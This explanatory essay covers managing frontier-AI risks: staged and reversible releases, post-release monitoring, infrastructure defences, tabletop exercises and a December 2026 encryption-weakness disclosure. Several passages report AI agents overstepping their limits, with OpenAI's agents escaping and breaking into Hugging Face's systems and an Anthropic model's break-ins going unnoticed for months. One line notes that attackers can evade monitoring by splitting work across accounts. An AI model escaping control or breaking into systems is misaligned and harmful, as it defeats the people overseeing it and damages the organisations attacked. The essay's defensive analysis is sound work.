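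A small trial can still miss a rare failure, just as a small test can. If 10,000 early users each use a model 20 times a day for two weeks, a failure that happens once in 10 million uses has about a 24% chance of appearing. Trusted testers also rarely misuse a model, so a trial without incidents is little evidence of what criminals will do with it.

The developer therefore has to keep watching for harms after the general release. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent for data theft and extortion and let it choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. North Korean workers had also used Claude to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies. A tester measuring dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to look for this fraud, since it takes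 mostly ordinary office skills.

Automated filters detect kinds of misuse that people have already described. To catch a new kind, staff have to investigate activity that is merely odd, such as an account that suddenly works around the clock. OpenAI had such a sign in early July, when its agents crashed the company's software store, but staff repaired the store and restarted the exam. Users also lose some privacy to monitoring, which can still miss an attacker who splits the work among several accounts or several companies' models.

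Companies can help each other by sharing what they notice. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins it had not known about. If OpenAI had reported its agents' first escape in late May, which the law mostly did not require, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier.

An incident report is more useful if its readers know at once how serious the event was. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* draws on two precedents: nuclear power, which has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, and international health rules, which oblige countries to raise an alarm within a fixed time even if they are still unsure. AI incidents are harder to classify. If a model copies itself out of a company's network and then does little else, the incident might be minor or the start of a disaster.

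### Releases that a company can reverse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everybody. Anthropic had to do this with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, under the government's export controls. In an emergency, the developer needs someone on duty with the authority to shut the model down, and an older model to fall back on. Its customers need a way to manage without the model. This gets harder as hospitals and power companies hand more work to AI agents, because turning the agents off could itself cause an emergency.

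A developer can switch off a model to stop people from getting more attack code from it, but can't take back the code it has already written. Once the developer has published the model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off, so it has to build safeguards into the model before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the new model's gain from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have.

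Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. During those 12 days, it could still have decided to withhold the weights if users had discovered something alarming. If a serious problem appears now, or if users restore the missing skills through further training, Moonshot can fix the next model but cannot fix the copies of this one that people have already downloaded.

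The release of a hosted model also becomes irreversible if someone steals the model. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Companies at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. Withdrawing a model is therefore less effective against a state, which could have stolen a copy, than against a criminal who uses the model through a paid account.

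### Defences that don't depend on the cause

A hospital with a recent backup of its records can restore them whether a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a burst pipe destroyed the originals. Such defences do not depend on a particular threat model, so they are useful against harms that nobody has listed. But they require money and time from people who had no part in building the AI. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

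Organisations can also limit the damage their own AI agents can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, recommend giving an agent only the tools and permissions that its task requires. An agent with read-only access to patient records can't delete them, even if it is given a bad instruction, is hijacked or has a fault from its training.

A deliberate cyberattack tested the defences of Britain's welfare department in late November 2026. The department took its online services for state pensions and disability payments offline as a precaution, and the government began a rapid review of every department's defences, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there had been more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, as LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*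 reports. The attack was disruptive, but the department could detect, contain and learn from it.

Strengthening defences in a hurry can also cause damage. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patching, as organisations raced to repair software flaws that AI had found. It also reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

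Whether a company should install a patch at once or test it first depends on the odds of an attack and of an outage. As an invented example, suppose a successful attack would cost the company $10 million and an outage from a faulty patch would cost $1 million. A week of testing would cut the chance of such an outage from 5% to 1%, which is worth $40,000. If attackers have a 2% chance of using the flaw during that week, waiting has an expected cost of $200,000, and the company should install the patch at once. If they have a 0.1% chance, the expected cost is only $10,000, and the company should test first. Many companies can avoid the choice by installing the patch on a few machines and watching them for a day, which is a staged release on the defender's side.

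### Rehearsing an emergency

Intelligence partners of the United States warned in June 2026 that attacks with frontier AI were months rather than years away. They told boards to make sure their defences work "under pressure", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. An organisation can use a *tabletop exercise* to check this before a real attack. In the exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one while organisers give them updates.

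The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They practised sharing information and coordinating their response to a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on what companies should report to the government and to one another, and how they should report it.

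The exercise addressed a gap that later mattered when, in July 2026, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer because it did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. But the exercise was a mild test, since it lasted four hours and the participants were cooperative specialists. Sharing information was also the easier part of what OpenAI needed to do. A harder exercise would give the on-call staff an ambiguous alert on a Saturday, make their manager unreachable, and test whether anyone stopped an expensive training run. It would also need to include people from a company under attack, because they may learn of the problem first.

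Mengesha proposes a permanent version of such planning. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do if a given event occurred and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find, for example, that a hospital's plan for an attack relies on an AI model that the developer would switch off. Companies that filed good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

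### The encryption warning of December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For instance, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Quantum computers may one day solve such problems quickly, so cryptographers have developed *post-quantum* encryption, which relies on different problems. The US standards agency NIST has published standards for it, and organisations are slowly switching to them.

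On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use while testing unreleased models. Both companies test what their models can do in cryptography, partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. Before the announcement, they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, a move they had expected to make in several years.

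The government had warned the public three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch at once. For systems that can't yet switch, the NSA suggested using longer keys with established methods as a stopgap. It also advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

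The secrecy was deliberate. In July, Anthropic had published two other attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a new signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing them therefore helped cryptographers and gave attackers nothing to use. But a method that works against systems people rely on can't be withdrawn once it is published, just as a model's weights can't.

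This is a good example of anticipation by companies and government together. The companies tested for a specific danger, found it before release, and told someone who could act. Their early warning was far more useful because defenders already had new standards to switch to, thanks to cryptographers' years of preparation for quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was unexpected but broadly within "the set of scenarios that we were contemplating", according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

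MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA also wants systems to have *cryptographic agility*, the ability to replace one encryption method with another quickly. This would help when any method fails, including a post-quantum one. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum methods. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the attack is far beyond any realistic computer, and that the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky warned against premature changes that could do more harm than good. NIST (2026) asked organisations to move with "both urgency and care".

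For days before the official warning, the companies' silence let rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, the best-known encryption method. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, called the situation "a clown show" because the companies said nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Saying early on what they had not broken would have calmed people, but it would also have told attackers where to look.

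Nor does faster switching protect everything. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they are able to. Cryptographers describe the problem with a simple inequality. If data has to stay secret for *x* years, the switch to new encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will break the old encryption in *z* years, then some secrets will come out too early whenever

x + y > z

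Suppose medical records should stay private for 20 years, switching to new encryption takes four years, and the current encryption lasts ten (*z*). The left side is then 24 and the right side 10. Even an immediate switch would leave 20 against 10, because records that somebody has already copied would still have the old encryption. Advances in AI may make *z* smaller, and the owners of the stolen data can do nothing about it.

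### What the public doesn't know about the weaknesses

The companies and governments have not named the affected algorithms. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid" but would not say whether an attack requires a quantum computer. Whitehouse's confirmation is the best evidence from outside the United States, though the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner.

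The timetables are also puzzling. OpenAI and Anthropic want to finish by mid-2027, yet the NCSC kept its target of around the end of 2030 for the most important British systems. The companies may have newer systems that are easier to change, or they may know something that makes them more worried. Outsiders can't tell, and they don't know when the companies made their discoveries or whether another country has made the same ones.

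VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She is probably right about a capable rival, but the rival may also benefit from continued research if it can steal the results from a company that can't keep out foreign spies.

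VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. If so, the voluntary testing described earlier is less voluntary in practice. The NSA may well be making good decisions, but outsiders can't check its criteria or find out which models it stopped.

### When recovery can replace prevention

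Mengesha argues that institutions without the capacity to recover have to rely almost entirely on prevention, even though prevention can't remove all the risk. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous incidents, the chance that at least one of 100 independent incidents gets through is about 63%. Companies invest too little in recovery because they would pay for it while the benefits would go to everyone.

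The encryption case supports this argument. Most organisations could not replace their encryption quickly, so the government had to rely on keeping the methods secret and asking companies to stop their research. This secrecy was unnecessary for the 70% of British traffic that was already protected. Once organisations have switched, a leak will matter much less and researchers will be able to publish more.

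How far the argument extends depends on the kind of harm. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *D* the damage if nobody responds, and *r* the share of that damage that a good response avoids. Then

expected damage = p × D × (1 − r)

For a cyberattack with a 10% probability and $10 billion of damage, the expected damage without any response is $1 billion. Halving the probability reduces it to $500 million, and so does a response that avoids half the damage. Whichever is cheaper should come first. But if the harm is permanent, a response can avoid almost none of the damage, so only lowering the probability helps.

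Stix and colleagues divide losses of control over AI in a similar way, by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as one. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Backups, exercises and the power to switch off a model could help enormously in such cases. A "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction, so no plan for afterwards would help. Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes first for such risks.

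Recovery also requires somebody to notice the harm and respond in time. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its model, and a person may never find out that a spy has copied their encrypted records. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, so a committee that needed a day to meet would have been too late. To stop a fast-moving attack, the people on duty need advance permission to disconnect systems, even though they will sometimes act on a false alarm.
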